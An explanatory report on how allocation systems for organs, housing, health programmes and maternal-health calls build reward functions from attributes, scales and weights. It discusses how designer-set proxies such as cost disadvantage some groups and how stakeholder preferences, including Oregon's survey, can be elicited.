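# Learning Reward Functions for Allocation Systems from Stakeholder Preferences and Measured Outcomes

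## What a reward function does in an allocation system

An allocation system is a procedure, usually software, that decides who gets a scarce good. The US transplant network uses one to rank the patients who could receive a donated lung. San Francisco uses one to refer homeless people to housing, and an Indian charity has used one to choose which mothers its health workers call each week. Societies have mostly ruled out selling these goods to the highest bidder, so they must use something other than price to decide who gets them.

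Many allocation systems use a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible recipient or outcome. The system then tries to make the total as large as possible. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software learns to choose actions that earn reward. Economists call such a function a utility or welfare function, and US transplant officials call theirs a composite allocation score. The people who build the system can write the function themselves, or they can derive it from the answers of people the system affects or from records of past decisions and their results.

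*From fair predictions to just decisions?* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest version of the allocation problem. An institution has X identical units of a good, which can't be split or shared, and more than X eligible candidates. It ranks the candidates on some criterion and gives one unit to each of the top X. For example, a bank with ten loans and a hundred applicants might rank the applicants by repayment history and lend to the top ten.

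### Attributes, rating scales and weights

When several things count at once, the usual device is a weighted sum. With three attributes it is

score = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3

An attribute is a recorded fact about a person, such as medical urgency or distance from a hospital. Attributes measured in different units, such as days and miles, can't be added together, so a rating scale first converts each attribute to points on a common range, and these points are the x's. The weights, w1 to w3, set how much each attribute counts relative to the others, and the list (w1, w2, w3) is the reward vector.

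The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the US transplant network, publishes its lung formula in full. HRSA's *guide to calculating lung composite allocation score* (2026) lists eight attributes, among them expected survival without a transplant, expected survival with one, blood type and distance. Each gets a rating between 0 and 100%, and the weights add up to 100. One of the worked examples is a 69-year-old whom the model expects to live 200 days of the next year without a transplant. The urgency rating for d days is

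rating = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

which comes to 13.69% for 200 days. Multiplied by the urgency weight of 23.6111, that gives 3.23 points. A straight-line scale would have given a rating of 45% and about 10.7 points. The gap of some seven points is larger than the 4.72 that the same patient earns for having once donated an organ. The curve is deliberate: it magnifies differences among the patients closest to death and flattens them among everyone else.

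*Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project* (Alcorn, 2020), a consultation paper for the network's lung committee, treats rating scales as mainly a matter of evidence and weights as a matter of values. This division works well for blood type, where donor records show how many organs a patient can accept, but less well for urgency. Survival data can show who is likely to die first, but not how steeply priority should rise as death approaches. HRSA acknowledges that value judgements shape some scales.

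### Four applicants for two places

Suppose a programme has two places and four applicants, and has rated each applicant from 0 to 1 on need, expected benefit and closeness. The last two columns of the table give the scores under two reward vectors, one that favours need and one that favours benefit.

| Applicant | Need | Expected benefit | Closeness | Need-heavy weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Benefit-heavy weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) |
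|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.65** | 0.41 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.59 | **0.59** |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.51 | **0.75** |
| D | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | **0.63** | 0.51 |

Applicant A's score under the need-heavy weights, for example, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. Under those weights, the places go to A and D. Under the benefit-heavy weights, they go to C and B, so both recipients change even though the facts about the applicants stay the same.

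B scores 0.59 under both sets of weights but gets a place only when A and D score lower, because places depend on how the scores compare. Under the need-heavy weights, B and D tie at 0.54 on need and benefit alone, so closeness decides the second place even though it has the smallest weight.

The weights in the table are far apart, but much smaller changes can have the same effect. If the weight on closeness stays at 0.1 and weight moves gradually from benefit to need, C and B get the places until the weight on need reaches about 0.47, B and D get them from there to 0.50, and A and D get them above 0.50. Moving the weight on need from 0.46 to 0.51 therefore replaces both recipients. Anyone who estimates weights from a survey or records has to ask whether the method is precise enough to tell such values apart.

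### From score to decision under a fixed budget

In *Local Justice* (1992), the political theorist Jon Elster classified how institutions hand out scarce goods. The economist Alvin Roth (1993) summarises the classes in a review of the book as selection, admission and placement. Selection means ranking people and working down the list until the good runs out. Admission means giving the good to everyone who passes a threshold. Placement means matching people to units that differ from one another.

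Lung allocation is selection, because the candidate with the highest score gets the first offer when a donor becomes available, and the offer passes to the next candidate if the patient or their transplant team declines. San Francisco's housing system looks more like admission, because a household needs a score within a set range. But the city's homelessness department, HSH, adjusts the ranges to the housing supply it expects. HSH's *San Francisco Coordinated Entry Prioritization Memo* (2026), effective 28 January, sets the range for adult permanent supportive housing at 123 to 160 points. For veterans the range starts at 90, because the city has proportionally more housing for them, so a veteran who scores 100 gets a referral that most other adults with that score do not.

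The same memo moved the range for young people's rapid rehousing from 115–122 to 0–90, because the department expected more places. Young people who score between 91 and 122 now fall outside the ranges for both youth programmes. The score measures how long people have been homeless, how vulnerable they are and what barriers to housing they face, but a higher score does not always bring more help.

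*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken et al., 2026) defines the general problem as choosing the rule that gives the highest average utility while serving no more than a fixed share of people. In one of its examples, a programme for job seekers at risk of long-term unemployment, helping someone has a utility of 1 if that person's outcome would be worse than some cutoff and 0 otherwise. The best rule is then to estimate each person's probability of an outcome worse than the cutoff and to serve people from the highest probability down until capacity runs out. Officials choose the cutoff that defines "worst-off", while the budget fixes how far down the list the programme can go.

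Allocation that repeats every week needs a further step, because today's choice affects who will need help later. ARMMAN, a non-profit organisation in India, sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, and its staff phone a few of them to keep them listening. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) uses data in which staff could make 71 calls a week for 2,127 eligible mothers. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, the system that scheduled such calls from April 2022 and reached more than 350,000 mothers. A mother counts as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The reward is 1 for an engaged week and 0 for any other, so the reward vector has two entries.

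SAHELI ranks mothers by a Whittle index, which it computes from that reward and from estimates of how likely each mother is to be engaged next week with and without a call. The index is the smallest bonus for *not* calling a mother that would make a planner indifferent between calling and not calling her. It is low for mothers who will listen anyway and for those whom a call would not persuade. The mothers with the highest indices get the week's calls.

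### Predictions, rewards and hard rules

A prediction estimates what will happen to a person, and a reward sets how much that outcome counts. Suppose a charity can call only one of two mothers. The first has a 70% chance of listening next week without a call and an 80% chance with one. The second has a 20% chance without a call and a 50% chance with one. If listening is worth 1 for each mother, a call adds 0.1 to the expected reward for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the second gets the call. If the charity decides that the first mother's listening is worth 4, perhaps because her pregnancy is more dangerous, calling her adds 0.4 and she gets the call instead, even though the predictions haven't changed.

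More data can correct a bad prediction, but data alone cannot show how much the predicted outcome is worth. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, point out that different departments or even different companies often handle prediction and decision-making. They hold the modeller responsible for making a sound prediction and telling the decision-maker what they need to know, and the decision-maker responsible for the consequences. A bank deciding whether to lend, for example, has to consider the interest rate and its own strategy as well as its estimate that someone will repay.

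Researchers disagree about where fairness belongs in this scheme. Kuppler and colleagues apply "fair" to prediction algorithms and "just" to allocation principles. A bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay may be following a just principle and still treat women unfairly, if its model underestimates how often they repay. Scantamburlo and colleagues reply that a prediction harms nobody until someone acts on it, so only the whole system can be fair or unfair. Both sides separate predictions from the decisions based on them, and this separation matters more than the dispute to someone repairing a system. A group can lose out through wrong predictions or through low weights, and changing the weights is a poor way to correct a faulty model.

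A hard rule, such as an eligibility limit, excludes people regardless of their other attributes, whereas a weighted-sum reward lets enough of one attribute make up for a lack of another. ARMMAN does not call mothers who already listen often, and in Jain and colleagues' data this rule reduced the number of eligible mothers from 7,668 to 2,127 before the reward function was applied.

US lung policy once applied a hard rule to distance as well. It sorted candidates into geographic zones and considered urgency only within each zone, so a very sick patient just outside a boundary ranked below healthier ones just inside it. Alcorn gives this as a main reason for moving to a points score. Since 2023 distance has been worth at most 15 points, and a candidate at any distance can outrank a nearby one. Medical eligibility remains a hard rule because urgency cannot make an unsuitable organ usable.

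### Each institution sets its own priorities

The need-heavy and benefit-heavy weights in the four-applicant example correspond to principles that real institutions follow. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) uses Elster's term "local justice" for how each institution decides which of its applicants receive the resource it allocates. Das assumes that a single number, w, can represent a person's welfare. An institution can then favour the people with the lowest w before allocation, as most US homelessness services do. It can favour those who will have the highest w afterwards, as some selective schools do, even if the school adds little to it. Or it can favour those whose w will increase most, as medics do when they sort the wounded in war.

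Das does not think any of these is right everywhere. Giving organs to less sick patients earlier might produce better results overall, yet transplant systems commonly put the sickest first, partly because people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them. Even when each decision looks just, the decisions together can leave one group badly off.

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) studied a cash transfer programme in Kenya and compared giving to the most deprived with giving to those the money would help most. By standard welfare criteria, targeting on deprivation alone was unattractive unless the planner had extremely redistributive preferences. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) reached a similar result but cautioned that the effect of help on a particular person is much harder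 to estimate than that person's risk. Much of the advantage of targeting by effect appeared in simulations with a more accurate estimator than practitioners have. Both results depend on how strongly the planner favours the worst-off, which somebody has to decide.

### Where the values come from

Designers often set the reward function themselves, as with the 0 and 1 in ARMMAN's call system, which are simple to state and easy to compute with. A second source is elicitation, or asking stakeholders structured questions, often about which of two people should come first. Stakeholders include recipients, people the system turns away, front-line staff, officials and the public. Das cites work on kidney exchange in which researchers asked people which patient attributes should count and estimated weights from their answers. The third source is records of what past decision-makers did or what later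 happened to the people they chose. These records often hold only a proxy outcome, such as cost in place of health.

A stakeholder's answer can express different things. When asked which weights to use, applicant C has every reason to express a self-regarding preference for the benefit-heavy ones, which give C a place. When asked how to choose among four strangers, C may well put need first, which is a fairness judgement. C's interest depends on whether the place would actually improve C's life, which C may not know. If survey questions don't specify which of these they are about, the answers will be a mixture that no later calculation can reliably separate.

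Self-regarding preferences also shape what people do once they know the rules. Roth recounts that US doctors began placing fetuses on a transplant waiting list so that they would build up waiting time and gain priority. Behaviour can also understate a person's interest. Verma and colleagues attribute some mothers' loss of engagement to unreliable phone access and some to a limited understanding of why the messages matter, so a mother who stops listening might still benefit from the messages.

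One weakness of fairness judgements is that people who judge for others apply their own standards. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle decided which patients would get dialysis. According to a history that Das quotes, its members relied heavily on "social worth", which they judged largely by economic status.

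## How rewards set by designers disadvantage some groups

With a designer-set reward, the people who build or run the system choose the outcome, attributes, scales and weights. Any of these choices can unintentionally lower a group's ranking, even if the rule doesn't include group membership. The best-documented case is a health-care tool whose makers deliberately left race out.

### Cost in place of health

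US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, such tools were then scoring about 200 million people a year in the United States.

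The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients scored by the tool between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

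The tool predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues looked to earlier research for other explanations, such as transport, work and childcare problems, discrimination by doctors, and mistrust of the health system. Because of this gap in costs, a score that predicted cost accurately underestimated how sick Black patients were. A better cost model would not have removed this bias, because it came from the outcome that the designers had chosen to reward.

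The study's most quoted figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No working tool could match this exactly, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a tool can only predict.

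In a second experiment, the researchers tested what changing the predicted outcome could achieve in practice. They trained three new models on the same data, each to predict a different outcome, and examined the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
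|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. But the patients selected this way accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. Neither illness nor cost measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. The designers assumed that the neediest patients would gain most, but the work on cash transfers in Kenya shows that the neediest people do not always gain most.

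Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random from each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health from each band would have given 26.9%.

### What happened to the cost-based tools

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then worked on an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to build the improvement into a later version of the tool.

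New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth the day after the study came out. They told the company to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. In the letter, they named the product as Impact Pro and called its results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Optum, the UnitedHealth business that sold the tool, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". In a statement preserved in the AI Incident Database, it argued that cost was one of many inputs to enrolment and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. The enrolment figures from the hospital in the study give that defence little support.

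The practice continued after it was publicized. In his testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that developers were still selling cost predictors as measures of "health risk". He added that poorer, rural and less-educated patients lose out in the same way, because they also get less care than they need.

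A federal rule issued in 2024 forbids health-care providers and insurers from discriminating through decision tools, including tools that allocate resources, as Fierce Healthcare noted. The version in force in early 2026, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires organisations to look for tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age and similar traits. This duty would have applied to the cost algorithm, which left out race but used age and sex. It would not apply to a tool that used only bills and diagnosis codes, which could still have the same fault as the cost algorithm and would still be subject to the general ban.

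### Attributes, scales and weights in a homelessness questionnaire

The US housing department, HUD, requires communities that receive its homelessness funding to assess people in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first. Many communities chose the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a questionnaire released in 2014. An interviewer asks about health, drug use, safety and daily life, and the answers produce a score from 0 to 17. The scoring guide recommends no housing help for a score of 0 to 3, short-term rental help for 4 to 7, and permanent supportive housing (a long-term home with services) for 8 or more.

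*Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) examined assessments from four US communities. In the three that used the standard questionnaire, 34.9% of white single adults scored 8 or more, compared with 31.0% of single adults of colour. In the study's statistical model, people of colour had 24% lower odds of a high score. The study found no significant racial difference among families overall.

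The attributes explain part of the gap. Race predicted the answers on 11 of the questionnaire's 16 subscales. White single adults were more likely to gain a point on eight, including mental health, emergency service use and medication. People of colour were more likely to gain a point on the other three: sleeping outdoors, lacking meaningful daily activity and having trouble with self-care. The medication subscale gives a point to people who don't take a prescribed drug or who misuse or sell painkillers. Someone who has never seen a doctor can't gain the point for not taking a prescribed drug, so the question may miss people with poor access to care, much as the cost algorithm did.

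The scoring also favours whichever group tends to report problems across more areas. Each subscale contains between one and six questions, and a single "yes" typically earns the subscale's one point. Someone with one problem in each of eight areas would score 8 and get a recommendation for permanent housing. Someone with three problems in each of four areas would score 4 and get a recommendation for short-term help, despite having twelve problems.

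Some scales treat groups differently by design. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* discusses a kidney function formula with an adjustment implying that Black people have healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people. The adjustment could delay a Black patient's access to a transplant. Other scales, such as the distance scale in the lung score, don't use group membership but affect people according to where they live.

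The VI-SPDAT's designers gave the subscales equal weight, so sleeping outdoors counts for no more than mismanaging a prescription. This weighting favours white people on balance, because eight subscales favour them and three favour people of colour. Wilkey and colleagues suggest reducing the inequity by using the items that people of colour report more often. Giving those items more weight would narrow the gap in scores, but it would improve the targeting of housing only if the items indicate who needs it.

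A gap in scores between groups does not prove bias, since one group might be more vulnerable. Checking for bias requires an independent measure of need. The evidence on what VI-SPDAT scores predict is mixed. The National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022) cites one study that found scores on the youth version predicted who would return to homelessness, and another study, of individual adults, that found the opposite.

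*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) examines scores on the questionnaire in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Black single adults averaged 7.5 and white single adults 8.4. Black and white clients with the same score were equally likely to enter a housing programme, but because Black clients scored lower on average, 14.5% of them entered one, compared with 17.6% of white clients.

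The researchers then rescored the same people with a model that predicts jail stays, psychiatric hospital stays and frequent emergency visits. Black and white clients scored almost the same, at 6.5 and 6.3 respectively on a scale of 1 to 10. Among those with the highest predicted risk, white clients had entered programmes more often. This suggests that the questionnaire understated Black clients' risk, if these outcomes are a fair measure of need. The outcomes are also proxies, and jail stays depend partly on whom the police arrest.

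### Whom the Bay Area's prevention programmes reached

Rewards set by designers do not always disadvantage the group that has historically lost out. In 2021 All Home, a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area, convened a working group to develop a way to find households at the highest risk of homelessness. The resulting programmes mainly pay overdue rent. Applicants answer 14 to 20 questions and get points for circumstances such as having a disability or no lease. Those who reach a local threshold get priority, and so does anyone who has been homeless in the past two years, whatever their score.

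In *Serving Highest Needs*, Klingmann and Gross (2026) analysed 54,769 applications to six of these programmes between May 2021 and July 2025. The California Policy Lab, a University of California research institute, published the analysis in August 2026. It compares applicants with low-income renters in the same areas who spend more than half their income on rent.

| Group | Share of at-risk renter households | Share of applicants |
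|---|---|---|
| Black | 21% | 39% |
| White | 38% | 19% |
| Aged 62 or older | 30% | 15% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 7% | 3% |
| With children at home | 30% | 39% |

Priority went to 61% of all applications, compared with 67% of those from Black applicants and 75% of those from applicants under 25. Some applicants with priority received no money, often because staff couldn't reach them or they no longer needed help. Overall, 33% of applicants got priority and were then paid, compared with 37–38% of Black applicants, Hispanic applicants, young applicants and families with children. These rates imply that Black applicants made up roughly 44% of those paid, about twice their share of at-risk renters.

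Whether this is too many depends on how closely the comparison group matches the people at risk of homelessness. Census data on rent and income don't show who has been homeless before or who has relatives who could help. Klingmann and Gross point out that Black people in the United States are about five times as likely as white people to experience homelessness, so a tool that finds high-risk households should select more of them. They are less sure that risk explains the large number of women with children, since most homeless people in the US are adults without children, and most are men.

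The shortfall among older people arises at the application stage, before scoring. The questionnaire gives extra points to households with a senior, but these points only help those who apply. Asian renters fall behind both in applying and in getting priority. In San Francisco they make up 31% of at-risk renters but 17% of applicants, and across the programmes only 49% of Asian applicants got priority. Klingmann and Gross suggest that language barriers, stigma and fear of contact with government may explain the low number of applications.

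The choice of attributes may matter as well. San Francisco gives points to people who say they have been "pressured to move out", whereas the other programmes require a past-due rent notice or an eviction case, which could miss tenants whose landlords threaten them informally. The analysis can't yet show whether the programmes help the right people, because it won't examine who became homeless until a second phase.

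### The argument against designer-set rewards

Critics can argue that designers lack knowledge that disadvantaged groups have about their own lives, that the data designers use describe those groups less accurately, and that errors persist because the people they harm have no say. If all this is true, a reward set by designers will tend to misrepresent what these groups need.

The claim about knowledge is well supported where designers write questions. Part of the VI-SPDAT came from research on a mostly white, male and chronically homeless population, and Wilkey and colleagues doubt that its question about broken relationships suits Black respondents, who may be less inclined to blame relatives for losing a home. In Allegheny County, former clients said in focus groups that the 45-minute interview could retraumatise people. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*,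 recommend developing algorithms with the people they are likely to affect, who are best placed to advise on hard ethical questions and historical context.

The claim is weaker for the cost algorithm. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, so the algorithm's designers could have learned this from published work. A patient might know that she had skipped appointments, but she was unlikely to know that the algorithm had counted her low bills as a sign of good health. Researchers found the error only because they had access to both the scores and the medical records.

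*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) describes records that understated Black participants' family history of disease, so a risk score that left out race underestimated their risk. Adding race to the model raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. This adjustment helped Black patients, whereas the one in the kidney formula could hurt them.

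Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT in 2020 with the model that Cheng and colleagues had used for rescoring. White clients' records were worse, averaging 0.82 after the change on the county's 0-to-1 measure of data quality, compared with 0.91 for Black clients. When records are thin, staff use a short survey instead, and the client keeps the higher of the two scores. Staff gave it to 24.5% of white clients and 11.8% of Black clients. After the change, 23.3% of white clients and 19.5% of Black clients entered programmes, so the gap had not closed. Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to the survey and partly to eligibility factors such as chronic homelessness, though few people took the survey and the pandemic overlapped with the change.

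Poor records also cause problems when stakeholders choose the rewards. If stakeholders vote to give illness a high weight but the system still measures illness by spending, the same patients lose out. Asking stakeholders about weights can't fix a faulty attribute unless they also learn how the system measures it.

The history of corrections is mixed, but the VI-SPDAT's critics did get results. Service providers and local officials had complained that it favoured white people. Wilkey and colleagues tested the complaint, and in 2020 OrgCode, which helped develop the tool, began to phase it out. The USC Center for AI in Society's *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* describes research in Los Angeles on how to make the local versions less biased. HUD's *Homeless System Response* (2020) advised communities to create an "all-stop" power to suspend an assessment policy that was working against racial equity.

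The cost-based health tools changed more slowly, even though researchers had measured the error and shown how to reduce it. Patients rarely knew a score existed, so few could complain. The health systems that bought the tools had their own reasons to care about future costs. In both cases, the pressure came mainly from professionals and officials rather than from the people the tools had ranked too low. Errors can therefore be corrected even when the people they harm have no formal say, but only if someone else has the access and the motive to act.

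### The case for designer-set rewards

A published rule is easy to inspect. Wilkey and colleagues could trace a racial gap to particular subscales because the VI-SPDAT's questions and points were known. But designers often keep their rules private, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that large-scale algorithms are usually proprietary and that outsiders rarely see how they work. A reward learned from stakeholders can also be published and inspected, although readers may find it harder to see why a weight has the value it does.

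When designers set the rewards, it is also clear whom regulators can hold responsible. HUD forbids communities to use an assessment that discriminates by race, sex, disability and other traits, and New York's regulators could order one company to justify one product. When weights come from thousands of survey answers, an organisation is still responsible for using them, but it can more easily present a discriminatory weight as the public's choice.

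The strongest argument for letting designers set rewards is that they can protect people who would be outvoted in a survey. Only 3% of applicants to the Bay Area programmes are under 25, so their answers would barely affect an average across all applicants. San Francisco and Napa County nevertheless chose to give young heads of household extra points.

The automatic priority for recently homeless people is a larger example. They make up 21% of applicants, and the other 79% would have a self-interested reason to vote against it. The rule secured priority for fewer than 2,000 applications, because 84% of recently homeless applicants scored high enough without it. It matters more as thresholds rise. When San Francisco raised its threshold from 8 points to 10 in September 2023, the share of applicants with priority fell from 73% to 60%, but recently homeless applicants kept theirs. In Solano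 and Sonoma counties, which set thresholds of 11 or 12, recently homeless people make up most of those with priority. Their protection depends on the programmes' managers keeping the rule.

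## Deciding whose preferences to collect

An organisation that wants stakeholders to set its weights must first decide which stakeholders to ask. The table lists the main candidates.

| Group | Reasons to ask them | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | They know what the good does for them in daily life | They may favour people like themselves, and the existing rule already worked for them |
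| People turned away | They bear the cost of the rule and may know what it misses | They have an interest too, and organisations often lose touch with them |
| Front-line staff | They see many cases and know which records are unreliable | They want their own clients to succeed |
| Officials | They know the law and the budget, and can put a rule into effect | They face political pressure and rarely live with the results |
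| Taxpayers | They pay for the programme | Paying supports a say in how much to spend more than in who comes first |
| General public | Anyone might need the good one day | Most have never needed it, so they may answer from stereotypes |

Staff and officials have interests of their own, even though they can look like neutral judges. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with policymakers in Los Angeles, which also uses the VI-SPDAT. Some suspected that scores were inflated, because clients know that a high score can bring housing and case managers want their clients housed. One said that staff have to comply when a politician asks for a particular person to get housing, whatever that person's score.

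### Why ask the people affected

If a designer sets a weight badly, a patient may rank too low and die, while the designer usually loses nothing. Patients therefore have a claim to be heard, even if they have no special knowledge.

People with a stake in an allocation have a reason to favour themselves. Leaving them out doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining groups also have interests and know less about the need. It works better to recruit people whose interests conflict, such as tenants who have been housed and people still waiting, and to ask them to choose between strangers.

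Affected people also know things that aren't in the records. One Los Angeles policymaker pointed out that a shared shelter can retraumatise someone who has spent a long time in jail. The policymaker also said the city's database doesn't always record which disability a client has, so a man with a prosthetic leg may look the same in it as a man with schizophrenia. Caseworkers often know such details, which is a reason to ask them too.

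An allocation rule depends on clients answering honestly and staff keeping good records, and both may be more willing to do so if they helped make the rule. Das describes a system in which stakeholders build models of their own views and the models then vote, and says that taking part increases buy-in. But people can accept a rule because someone consulted them, even if nothing they said affected it. Their participation makes the rule more legitimate only if they had some influence on it.

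### Oregon's telephone survey

Asking the general public avoids some of the self-interest but risks prejudice. Oregon's attempt to ration health care is an example. In 1987 the state stopped paying for certain transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It moved the $1.1 million a year, which had paid for about 11 patients, to prenatal care for more than 1,500 women. Roggin (1994), in *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA*, recounts what followed. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died after the state refused to fund a bone marrow transplant, and the publicity forced the legislature to reconsider. The legislature decided to extend Medicaid to almost everyone below the poverty line, but to pay only for treatments that ranked high enough on a priority list. A commission of five doctors, four health-care consumers, a nurse and a social worker drew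 up the list.

To estimate how much good each treatment did, the commission needed to know how bad different conditions were. In early 1990 a university team telephoned 1,001 Oregonians, who rated disabilities and symptoms from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 ("good health"). A condition's weight was the average amount people took off for it. Using a walker or a self-controlled wheelchair took 0.373 off a perfect score of 1, and being in bed or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else took off 0.560. Medical panels estimated how likely patients were to end up in each state with and without treatment. The treatment's net benefit was the difference in expected quality of life between the two.

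The survey was only one influence on the list. The commissioners sorted 709 condition-treatment pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories using their own scores. They ordered the pairs within each category by net benefit and then adjusted the list by hand, moving 40% of the pairs by at least 50 places. The legislature agreed to fund the first 587 pairs.

Oregon needed federal permission, and on 3 August 1992 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused it. Most of the Americans with Disabilities Act had come into force eight days earlier. In its analysis, HHS (1992) wrote that the survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". The commission had acknowledged in its own report that people who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than did people who had not.

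The department also objected that the commissioners' expert judgement was discriminatory, because their hand adjustments had favoured treatments that restored health and independence. It found no medical reason to rank liver transplants for cirrhosis 366th when alcohol was not the cause but 690th, below the funding line, when it was.

It is less clear how much the survey distorted the ranking. HHS cited an analysis by Oregon that replaced every survey value with 0.5. More than 120 services moved at least 30 places, and one moved 161. But using the same value throughout removes every difference between conditions, including differences that disabled people would accept, so the analysis overstates the effect of prejudice.

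In *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA, 1992) found 12 conditions that people with and without experience of them rated significantly differently. Those with experience rated all 12 as less bad. Using only their ratings would have moved 45 condition-treatment pairs, or 6%, by ten or more lines in a ranking without hand adjustments. Six pairs would have crossed the funding line, three in each direction.

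Rating a disability as less severe does not always help disabled people get care. Respondents who had never needed a walker or wheelchair subtracted 0.385 from their ratings for using one, while the 78 who had needed one subtracted 0.238. The table applies both figures to two hypothetical treatments.

| Treatment | Benefit using outsiders' rating | Benefit using experienced people's rating |
|---|---|---|
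| Saves a life, but the patient will need a wheelchair | 1 − 0.385 = 0.615 | 1 − 0.238 = 0.762 |
| Spares a patient from needing a wheelchair | 0.385 | 0.238 |

Using ratings from people who have experienced a disability raises the value assigned to saving a disabled person's life and lowers the value assigned to preventing or reversing the disability. OTA found that using these ratings usually moved a treatment down the list.

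### What Oregon changed

Oregon dropped the survey data. Its revised list of November 1992 ranked treatments by whether they prevented death, then by whether they left patients without symptoms, and then by cost. It gave liver transplants for all types of cirrhosis the same rank but excluded patients who were still drinking.

The Clinton administration approved Oregon's plan in March 1993 on 29 conditions. According to NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?*, the administration asked for further changes because of a Justice Department opinion from that January. One condition required Oregon to stop ranking treatments by whether they left patients free of symptoms, since some disabled people can never be symptom-free. For the final list, the commissioners ranked treatments by prevention of death and then by cost, and adjusted the order for community values such as maternity care and comfort for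 the dying.

These changes removed the public's stereotypes about disability, but they also removed most of what the survey had recorded about suffering short of death. Oregon could instead have surveyed more people living with each condition. HHS might have rejected that too, because it objected to any method that deliberately rationed care by linking quality of life to disability.

The argument over how Oregon ranks treatments continued for decades. The National Council on Disability (NCD, 2022) reported that Oregon had confirmed it still used quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. The Oregon Health Authority's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* describes later lists as ranking broad categories by public input and commissioners' judgement, and treatments within each category by health impact and effectiveness.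 The Authority says the federal government has given the state until 1 January 2027 to stop denying coverage because of a treatment's position on the list.

### When deprivation lowers what people ask for

The wheelchair users may have given milder ratings because they knew more than outsiders about living with a disability, or because they had come to expect less. Philosophers call the second possibility an adaptive preference. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes it as a mismatch between a person's actual situation and their assessment of how well they are doing.

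Martha Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad but "a part of women's lot in life", not a violation of her rights. She eventually left, came to hold firm views about her bodily integrity, and began helping other women report violence to the police. If she had been surveyed during her marriage, she might have expressed little demand for protection even though she badly needed it.

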